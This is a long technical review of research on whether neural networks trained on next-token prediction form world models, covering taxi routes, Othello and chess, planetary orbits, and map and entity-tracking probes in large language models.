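In both domains, the networks trained on random data had much more coherent models. Vafa's explanation, in the MIT article, is that random Othello games show every possible move, including bad ones a champion would never make. Similarly, random walks show which turns exist, including ones that shortest paths omit because they don't help reach the destination.

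The comparison between taxi networks isn't a clean test of this idea, because the random-walk network also had more data than the others and was larger than the shortest-path one. But the noisy-shortest-path network was as large as the random-walk network and had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, yet its compression score was slightly worse than the shortest-path network's (0.05 against 0.10). More data and a larger network did not help when the extra routes were still efficient. The variety of the routes is therefore the most plausible explanation, although the random-walk set was nearly three times the size of the noisy one.

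Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on random or high-quality chess games and had each one play against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Two of the networks had nearly perfect scores on ordinary games, but against this opponent, the one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games, and the one trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40%.

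The human-game network was less reliable than this suggests. When games began with 60 random moves, 30 from each player, the network made an illegal move 86% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity think that training on good play keeps a network in familiar positions because the network learns to concentrate its predictions on a few strong moves. In chess, however, the network trained on random games was not more reliable than the one trained on human games.

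These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. The chess opponent tests only whether the network's top choice is legal, and a network can do well on that if it knows a few good moves in most positions. The coherence tests cover every move the network allows, and a network can learn the full set of legal moves more directly from random data.

### Training for longer, and for more than the next turn

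Later studies have retrained the taxi networks. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) made 30 training passes through the shortest-path data. Their ordinary network scored 0.11 for compression and 0.36 and 0.21 for distinction, and it completed 69% of routes with 1% detours. These figures are all within about 0.01 of the originals, so the failure on shortest paths is reproducible and does not seem to come from too little training.

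Zhong and colleagues then trained networks to predict several turns ahead instead of one. They reasoned that this should bring together the internal representations of histories with the same future. It can also create false links between different places that lead to the same destination, so they added a penalty that keeps the network's forecasts close to its actual later activations. With the penalty and a range of eight turns, the location probe's accuracy rose from 93% to 97%, but the map became little more coherent. Compression rose only to 0.14, distinction precision fell to 0.29, and success with detours rose only to 73%.

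Teoh and colleagues found that the random-walk network was still improving after the single pass through the data that Vafa and colleagues used. They trained a network with as many layers but far fewer parameters for six passes. Its compression precision was 0.65, compared with 0.50 in the original study, and it completed 85% of routes when three-quarters of the turns were replaced, compared with 74%. Some of this gain may come from easier tests, because they used only destinations within 50 steps to avoid mistaking bad planning for a bad map. Still, the original result probably understated what next-token training can achieve on these routes.

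Teoh and colleagues also proposed a remedy. A transformer, unlike a recurrent network, can access the whole list of turns, so it doesn't have to reduce two routes to the same summary when they reach the same intersection. Their method adds a small second network during training that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next turn. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the internal state must contain everything in the history that helps predict the future.

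In practice, this raised compression precision from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with detours from 85% to 95%. The reconstructed map still had imaginary streets, but they were sparse and mostly local. The proof explains why the method might help, but it does not guarantee a perfect compression score, because the internal state may also contain irrelevant details.

These experiments also show that compression precision only imperfectly predicts how well a network handles detours. Vafa and colleagues had defended their tests partly by arguing that networks with better scores handled detours better. But a network that Teoh and colleagues trained with another multi-turn method scored only 0.32 for compression, half the ordinary network's score, and did slightly better with detours (87%). A third method left compression at 0.64 but raised success with detours to 95%. A network can apparently treat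 one intersection as several states and still find its way from each.

### The threshold and the need for known rules

All the coherence scores depend on a cut-off for which turns count as allowed, because trained networks give every token some probability. Balogh and Jelasity object that the choice of 1% is ad hoc. A legal turn may have a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, and the test scores this trivial difference as a complete disagreement. This can happen even to a good predictor, because a turn away from the destination is legal but very unlikely when a random walk has few steps left.

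Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds. A lower threshold makes the compression test easier, because the network allows more turns after both histories. If it becomes too low, the network allows almost everything and can no longer tell different states apart. For the random-walk network, the results were:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
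|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The score of 0.46 differs from the earlier 0.50 because this check used a smaller sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network has an incoherent world model at every threshold. This is convincing for the two networks trained on shortest paths, whose distinction scores never exceeded 0.48, but harsh for the random-walk network, which comes fairly close to the true map at a threshold of 0.01%. The random-walk network doesn't get a perfect score at any threshold, but how incoherent it appears depends heavily on which threshold is used.

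Balogh and Jelasity also object to the standard itself, citing Gold's proof that a learner cannot in general identify a language from examples alone. They therefore test only whether a model's chosen moves are valid. But Gold's proof concerns infinite sets of possible languages, while 4,580 fixed intersections and eight directions allow only finitely many street maps. A learner with enough examples could in principle identify the right one, so the proof does not account for the taxi networks' failure to recover the map.

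A more serious limitation, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tests require a domain with finitely many states. The domain must also have fixed rules, and a researcher must be able to find two histories that lead to the same state. Street maps and board games meet these conditions. Balogh and Jelasity's method needs only a way to check whether a continuation is valid, so it covers more complicated rules, but a model that always followed one safe line of play could pass even if it had not learned which other moves were legal. Neither method can be applied directly when nobody can say which continuations are valid, as is the case for most ordinary text.

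## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

The coherence tests for taxi routes need a finite set of states, so they do not work for planets, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues used a transfer test instead. They trained a network to predict orbits, then gave it new tasks that depend on the same physics, such as working out the gravitational force on a planet. Although the network predicted orbits very accurately, its force predictions were very poor.

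The experiment imitates a famous step in the history of astronomy. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict planets' positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as tides and falling apples.

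### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes an imaginary solar system with one to ten planets. A program chose the masses and orbits at random and calculated each planet's path from Newton's laws, ignoring the planets' weak pull on each other. The sequence lists the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of one week in half the sequences and six months in the rest. It contains no masses, velocities or forces.

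To turn positions into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU; 1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the sun). Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences.

The model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training set. Compared with a baseline that predicts every planet will stay where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

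The state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which together determine all later positions. If the network has a Newtonian world model in Vafa and colleagues' sense, it should generalise to new tasks based on this state.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some extrapolations over others when it has little data. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little further on a new task, and examines only the answers, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

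Their simplest case is a counter that moves along a row of five squares. It starts on square 1, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. "Right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both leave it on square 2. The state is the current square, and the test has four steps:

1. Give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take 100 sequences, label each one according to its final square, and fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the labels.
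3. Use the copy to label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, starting again from the original network, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The test measures consistency instead of accuracy because, in domains with many states, the 100 examples will not cover every state. Either label is a reasonable guess for a missing state, but a network that generalises by state should give the same label to every sequence that leads to that state.

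Write $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the answer to input $x$ after fine-tuning on a random dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the state that $x$ leads to. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same answer. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is

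$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big),$$

the probability that two inputs with different states get different answers. Both are necessary, since a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner would give different states the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

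On the row of five squares, a transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that keeps a running summary of the sequence, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The other three networks tested also keep a running summary, and all scored higher than the transformer on both measures. A likely reason, as with the taxi routes, is that a transformer doesn't have to reduce two histories to the same summary.

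Orbits rarely share the same state, so the orbital version measures similarity. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They fine-tuned the transformer on each task, and also trained an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. If the transformer generalised by state, it would give similar answers to two inputs whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

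### Forces without a law

The force test is easier to interpret, because force is a quantity a physicist would want to know. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well, so the labels contained enough information to do better.

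This failure is striking because the task is simple. The researchers scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest had length 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The scaled forces depend only on the direction of the sun and the planet's relative distance from it, and the network receives the positions of both bodies.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. From the transformer's predictions it produced five different formulas, including

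$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five laws don't include the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The formulas show that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network uses five other laws. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each "galaxy" was a random selection of 1,000 test points. If the predictions are inaccurate, a search for a short formula will partly fit their errors. Those errors differ from one selection to the next, so the search can produce different formulas.

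Another objection is that the positions may not reveal the masses. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, although the force does. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula for that network was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which correctly weakens with distance but leaves out $m_2$ and falls off exponentially instead of as $1/r^2$.

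They also gave a small version of the test to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied.

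### Boards grouped by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe with random labels on five types of network trained on Othello, with the board as the state. All five chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer with the same design but no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves hadn't raised either score.

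More labels did not make the transformer generalise by board either. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, D-IB increased from 0.36 to 0.85, but R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The transformer got better at distinguishing different boards but treated identical boards less alike, which suggests that it was fitting details of the move order.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. The other four networks were also worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves.

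These findings have a less interesting explanation too. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, and a mistake about one disc often makes no difference to the next move. But Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give an independent reason to expect this pattern. They distinguish three ways in which training can lead a transformer to represent a square:

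- The square affects the next move, so representing it directly improves the next prediction.
- The square affects a later move, and the network can look back at the earlier representation when it predicts that move.
- The network applies the same parameters at every step, so a calculation it learned for positions where the square matters also runs where it doesn't.

Only the second and third routes apply to squares that are irrelevant to the next move. In an Othello network, linear probes read these squares less accurately than relevant ones. Rofin and colleagues also estimated how much each route contributed during training. For irrelevant squares, the direct route's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two routes' contributions were positive. Next-token training therefore also teaches a network about irrelevant squares, but less thoroughly.

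Vafa and colleagues also report results more favourable to the networks. They fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board, whether Black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and which colour had more along the edges. Training on Othello moves beforehand helped all five types of network on all three tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy on the first task from 75% to 96%.

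A network must represent the discs' colours to answer such questions reliably, so the claim that Othello networks make little use of the board on new tasks is too general, though it holds when the labels are arbitrary and the examples are few. Vafa and colleagues point out that the networks with better probe scores also did better on the three tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. With only five networks, a correlation near the low end of that range could easily be due to chance.

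### Bins, noise and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbital network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They first point to the 7,000 bins, which a transformer handles as separate tokens with no built-in order. Each bin begins as a random list of 768 numbers, so bin 3,568 is initially no closer to bin 3,569 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

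Liu and colleagues checked how well the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned the bins' coordinates. The best linear function from a bin's list of numbers to its coordinate had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly between −50 and 50 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot compute distances, and therefore cannot compute forces.

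However, the same network predicted positions far more precisely than that, so it must represent them in another form, perhaps a nonlinear one or one that appears only in later layers. Liu and colleagues accept that a nonlinear map is possible in principle. The bins are a plausible cause of the failure, but this measurement doesn't prove it.

Liu and colleagues then trained smaller networks on simulated orbits with continuous coordinates. These remove the need to learn a map, but they let small errors build up, because each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from a slightly inaccurate history. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions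 than bins at every dataset size. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better, and the build-up of errors in Liu and colleagues' networks trained without noise suggests a reason.

Even these more accurate networks did not consistently follow Newton's approach. When a network received up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the two most recent positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

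### Two ways to predict the same orbit

A simple orbit shows how similar the output of the two approaches can be. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star of mass $M$, in units where $GM = 1$, so that it moves through one radian per unit of time. With a time step of 0.2, its last two positions might be $(0.9801, -0.1987)$ and $(1, 0)$.

A Newtonian predictor starts from the idea that, without gravity, the planet would repeat its last movement. It then adds the effect of the star's pull:

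$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}.$$

Here the last term is $0.04 \times (1, 0)$, so the prediction is

$$(2, 0) - (0.9801, -0.1987) - (0.04, 0) = (0.9799,\ 0.1987).$$

A Keplerian predictor fits an ellipse to the past positions, which in this case gives the circle. The planet covered 0.2 radians in the last step and moves at a constant speed, so the next position is

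$$(\cos 0.2,\ \sin 0.2) = (0.9801,\ 0.1987).$$

This is the true position. The Newtonian prediction is slightly off because it treats the force as constant during the step, and a shorter step would reduce the error. If the radius were 1 AU, the two predictions would differ by about 1% of the width of one of Vafa and colleagues' bins. Both would fall in the same bin, so a next-token test could not distinguish the two predictors.

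Kepler's ellipses may even be better than Newton's law for accurate prediction. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks that saw more past positions predicted the future better, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from recent positions. Ellipses were probably even more useful for the original data. A planet 0.3 AU from a star like the sun completes an orbit in about 60 days, so it goes round three times between observations that are six months apart. The force at the last observed position then helps little unless the network simulates many small steps in between.

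Shortening the network's memory would also not work on the original data. Liu and colleagues always set $GM$ to 1 in their simulations, whereas Vafa and colleagues' stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the sun. If $GM$ were 2 in the example above, the same two positions would be followed by $(0.9399, 0.1987)$. Two positions are therefore not enough for a network to determine the star's mass.

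The probe for force is also weaker evidence than its near-perfect score suggests. Rearranging the equation above gives the force as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe could therefore recover the force's components from any network that retains its two inputs and predicts the next position well. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network to see whether its predictions changed, nor did they repeat the transfer test with their Newtonian network.

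In the later paper *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins but also trained networks to output physical quantities calculated from the simulation. Training them on angular momentum improved the predicted orbits, even though the networks did not use this extra output when generating the orbits. But the researchers caution that more accurate values for these quantities do not automatically make long predictions more reliable.

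#### Kepler's model as a world model

A model can fail to find Newton's law and still have a world model. When $GM$ is fixed, a planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel contain the same information as its position and velocity, so two situations that count as the same state in one description also do in the other. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so they could not distinguish an ideal Keplerian learner from an ideal Newtonian one.

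Newton's description gives the force directly, while calculating it from an ellipse takes more work. If something knocked a planet off course, a force rule could predict its new path from only two new positions, but an ellipse fitted to the planet's whole history would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

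Nobody has shown that Vafa and colleagues' original network predicts orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did, because Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in their own networks. Nor has a set of unrelated rules been identified inside the original network. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes it as "a patchwork of heuristics" that was accurate for every solar system in the training set. But the network was also accurate on new solar systems, and fitting ellipses would explain that success without a patchwork.

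### Whether failed transfer shows that no model was there

A network that doesn't generalise by state after fine-tuning lacks the world model under Vafa and colleagues' 2025 definition. It might still have one under the representational definition, because it could represent the state and use it for its original task while fine-tuning changes its output in some other way.

For example, Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network saw only the answers and code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. It learned all seven tasks, and a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in its activations revealed a recognisable map of the world.

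Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After training on questions about angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on questions about distances, it could use them only for distances. In further runs that combined two tasks, errors in the new cities' decoded locations were nearly ten times larger when one of the tasks was distance. A network that had the invented cities in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

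The network had a good map, but some kinds of fine-tuning bypassed it. Park concludes that further training may not use a representation, even a well-organised one. Failed transfer is therefore weaker evidence against a representation than it first appears, because a network with a world model can also fail to transfer.

Park tested whether a network could add new places to its map, whereas Vafa and colleagues' orbital experiment tested whether a network could calculate something new about familiar kinds of orbits, which should be easier if the state is already represented. The Othello evidence offers a closer comparison. Interventions showed that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues' transformer learned the same task, but when it was trained on arbitrary labels, it did not generalise well according to the board position. They did not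 look for a board representation inside their network, so it may have represented the board less well than Othello-GPT did.

Training only a linear readout of the network's activations on the same few force labels, with the network's parameters unchanged, could separate these explanations. If this worked where full fine-tuning failed, the activations must have already contained information about force in a simple form. If both failed, the network might still represent an ellipse from which force is hard to calculate.

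A network's world model is of little help on new scientific problems if fine-tuning cannot make use of it. Researchers already use predictive systems to study undiscovered chemical compounds and unknown proteins, where nobody can check the answers against a known law. Vafa said in MIT's article *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

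## Large language models: maps, facts and consistent answers

A researcher who studies Othello, taxi routes or simulated orbits can calculate the true state and compare the network with it. Large language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary text, and nobody could write down the full state of everything it describes. Researchers therefore test these models on subjects where the facts are easy to check, such as the locations of cities, or on small invented situations that fit into a prompt (the text a user gives the model).

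### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They compiled six lists: places around the world, places in the United States, places in New York City, historical figures, creative works (songs, films and books), and newspaper headlines. The world list has 39,585 places, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and the list of historical figures has 37,539 entries.

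They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations for its last token. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or the date of a death, release or headline. On held-out names, probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. The result for places in New York was much worse, at 0.36, probably because most of the places on that list are obscure. Probes were more accurate on larger models, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

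A probe can fit well even if the model has no map and represents only which country each place is in. If each country has its own direction in the activations, the probe can learn to multiply each direction by that country's latitude. It would then put every place near the centre of its country, but the geography would come from the probe's training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves. To test it, they trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.07 when the probe had been trained on other places from the same country and 0.16 when it had not. The probes tended to put a missing country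 in the right position relative to other countries, but not at its actual coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, since it might instead represent a hierarchy of regions.

### Geography in the word counts

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that counts of which words occur together already contain rough geography, because texts about neighbouring places mention the same languages, politicians and weather. They therefore think more work is needed to show that Llama-2's map is learned and not already present in the input.

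Llama-2's input here is a name, not a table of word counts. The counts summarise a whole body of text, so the network had to extract any such information during training, and in that sense it did learn its map. But the objection still weakens the more interesting claim that the network inferred where places are, because it may only have learned which names appear in similar contexts.

Gurnee and Tegmark mention earlier studies that recovered locations from word statistics, but point out that these covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore ran the comparison on their own lists. It uses static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes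 the name at all. A second set of vectors has one for each Wikipedia article, which separates places that share a name. These are the results for the names that have an article vector (the errors are medians):

| Source of the prediction | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Error | $R^2$, year of death | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
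| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word associations can therefore account for much of the fit, and some of these associations aren't about location itself. For example, the vectors for names of places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of places further west are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue.

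Llama-2 was still much more accurate about places, even though the article vectors came with the right place already identified and came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the lists. Barenholtz replies that Llama-2's advantage is mostly in sorting places into the right country. Sorting by country is enough for a high score, because a predictor that gave every place its country's average coordinates would have an $R^2$ of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true coordinates was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

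Another of Barenholtz's results shows that Llama-2 does represent something about location within countries. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe probably neglected this finer information because getting the country right reduced its error far more. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict, so simple word vectors explain only part of the information. Richer associations might explain the rest, since a language model learns from far more text than the static vectors did and takes context into account.

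The hardest test left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. For the missing continents, Llama-2 and all the static vectors gave worse predictions than assigning every place the same average coordinates. A probe trained on part of an accurate globe should have been able to predict coordinates in Africa or Asia. For historical figures from a missing period, Llama-2 did slightly better than predicting the average ($R^2$ of 0.19), while the word vectors did slightly worse.

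*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the same idea beyond places and dates. Words close together in a taxonomy, a tree of categories and subcategories, also tend to occur together in text, and the paper derives from this how the tree's structure would appear in word vectors. An orderly arrangement of concepts inside a language model is therefore not, on its own, a sign that the model has learned more than word statistics.

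### Whether the model uses its map

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons that track space or time. In the smallest Llama-2 model, one neuron's activity rises and falls with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a prompt that named a famous work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", then fixed this neuron's activity at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

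Other neurons respond to location. Switching off one of them worsened the model's predictions about climate in Wikipedia articles more than its other predictions. Switching off another cut the probability of the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna to about a seventh of its original value.

These interventions show that the model uses some information about time and place, but decades, climates and continents are coarse categories that it could have learned from word associations. Neither experiment moved a city on the model's internal map to see whether its answers about distances and directions changed to match. That would be closer to flipping a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board.

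*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment using short descriptions of where objects are. The researchers identified three directions in a model's activations that correspond to left and right, above and below, and in front and behind. When they pushed the activations along one of these directions and asked the model where an object was, its answers tended to change accordingly, though "in front of" was harder to control than single-word relations. They conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to produce answers. However, they pushed the activations at the last token before the answer, so they may simply have made the word "left" or "right" more likely.

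Studies disagree about how general these representations are. *From Text to Space* (2025) reports that, in navigation tasks on a grid, a core set of units forms the same spatial model whatever the prompt, context or task. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports almost the opposite. The representations for relations between objects, for orientation and for coordinates had little in common, and they soon faded. Probes recovered spatial facts with an $R^2$ of at most 0.40, although editing the middle layers did shift the model's answers. Both studies may be right, because they used different tasks. A model could have a stable map for one kind of grid but no single map for spatial questions in general.

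### Family trees with invented names

Word associations help much less when a prompt introduces relations between unfamiliar names. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models on 14 kinds of relation, including family ties and comparisons of age. In a typical prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The model has to work out how Alice and Carol are related. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually could, and they did just as well when the names were random three-letter strings.

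Qin and colleagues then asked how a model stores what it has read. It might attach "has mother Alice" to Beth as a fact about her. Or it might represent the family structure separately, as a set of roles, and attach a name to each role. They distinguished these possibilities by combining activations from two prompts:

1. Record the activations for "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol".
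2. Record the activations for a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and Eve has a daughter, Fiona.
3. In the first set, replace the activations for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve".
4. Ask who Eve's relatives are.

If the model stores facts about individuals, it should still name Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it treated Alice as Eve's mother. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second clause of the first prompt still contained Beth's activations. The model had put Eve into Beth's role in the whole family. A record of word order cannot explain this, because replacing the first "Beth" in the text would make Eve Alice's daughter but leave Carol as Beth's daughter.

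The way names and roles combine is simple. If $\mathbf{a}(n, s)$ is the list of activations for name $n$ in role $s$, then approximately

$$\mathbf{a}(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s).$$

The difference between the activations for two family roles is therefore about the same whoever fills them. Adding this difference to one person's activations and subtracting it from another's should make the two swap roles, and the model's answers changed as if they had. Qin and colleagues could also plant false memories by editing the entries that a transformer uses to retrieve information from earlier words.

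These models mostly store links between pairs, such as Alice to Beth and Beth to Carol, and combine them when a question requires it. They do not seem to put everyone on a single chart. The links still represent the state the prompt describes, and the edits show that the answers depend on them. By the representational definition, this is better evidence of a world model than the map in Llama-2, though only for a situation with three people and two stated relations.

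Stories are harder because the facts change. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models can keep track of people and things in naturalistic narratives. Models with fewer than a billion parameters could partly do this, and large enough models were more accurate than people. People and models both did worse as the situation became more complicated. These tests measure only output, so they do not show how the models keep track.

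Researchers know less about how models update their record when something moves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that earlier work on the internal mechanisms of full-scale models studied fixed facts, such as which box an apple is in, rather than what happens when someone adds or removes an object. The paper analyses adding and removing separately.

All this work needs access to a model's activations, so it relies on open models. The largest that Qin and colleagues used had about 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on companies' leading commercial models, so they have to rely on those models' answers.

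### Repeated mistakes and contradictory answers

One way to learn about a model is to check whether its answers are consistent with each other. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) did this with gpt-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They studied its mistakes because correct answers are less informative. Two unrelated methods will often agree when both are right, but they are less likely to make the same unusual mistake.

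In tests, gpt-4o made the same mistakes regardless of how a question was phrased or what language it was in. But its answers to substantially different questions that depended on the same information were often inconsistent with each other.

Rome is slightly further north than New York, though many people assume the opposite. If a model says that New York is further north, in English and in Italian, however the question is worded, then something more abstract than the wording probably determines its answer. But if it also gives the correct latitudes when asked for them separately, 41.9 degrees for Rome and 40.7 for New York, it cannot be answering both questions from one map.

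Neither finding is conclusive. A model might repeat a mistake in several languages because people make the same mistake in all of them and the training text contains it. A contradiction might come from a slip in reasoning, just as a person with a good atlas can look up two latitudes and still compare them wrongly. Wolfram and Schein conclude that gpt-4o's answers may not reflect a single universal world model, which leaves open whether it has several smaller ones.

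The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* suggests why this might happen. It compares a language model to an improvising actor who plays whatever character a conversation seems to call for. The characters know different things, so a model that switches between them may contradict itself. In the replies, the author says that language models do have world models, but only as "a bunch of fragments". One commenter objects that training better explains many false answers, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer a confident guess to "I don't know". If so, a model could have a coherent map and still give answers that contradict it. The post acknowledges that people also use different models of the world for different purposes, so switching is a problem only when a language model does it badly.

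#### Asking the same question twice

Most research on consistency uses a much easier test, which is to ask the same question again. Current models do well on it. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked several models 270 questions about security and privacy, ten times each. GPT 5.5 gave consistent answers to 97% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 to 94% and Claude 4.7 to 92%. The standard was fairly lenient, since it required only that the ten answers be more likely to support one another than not.

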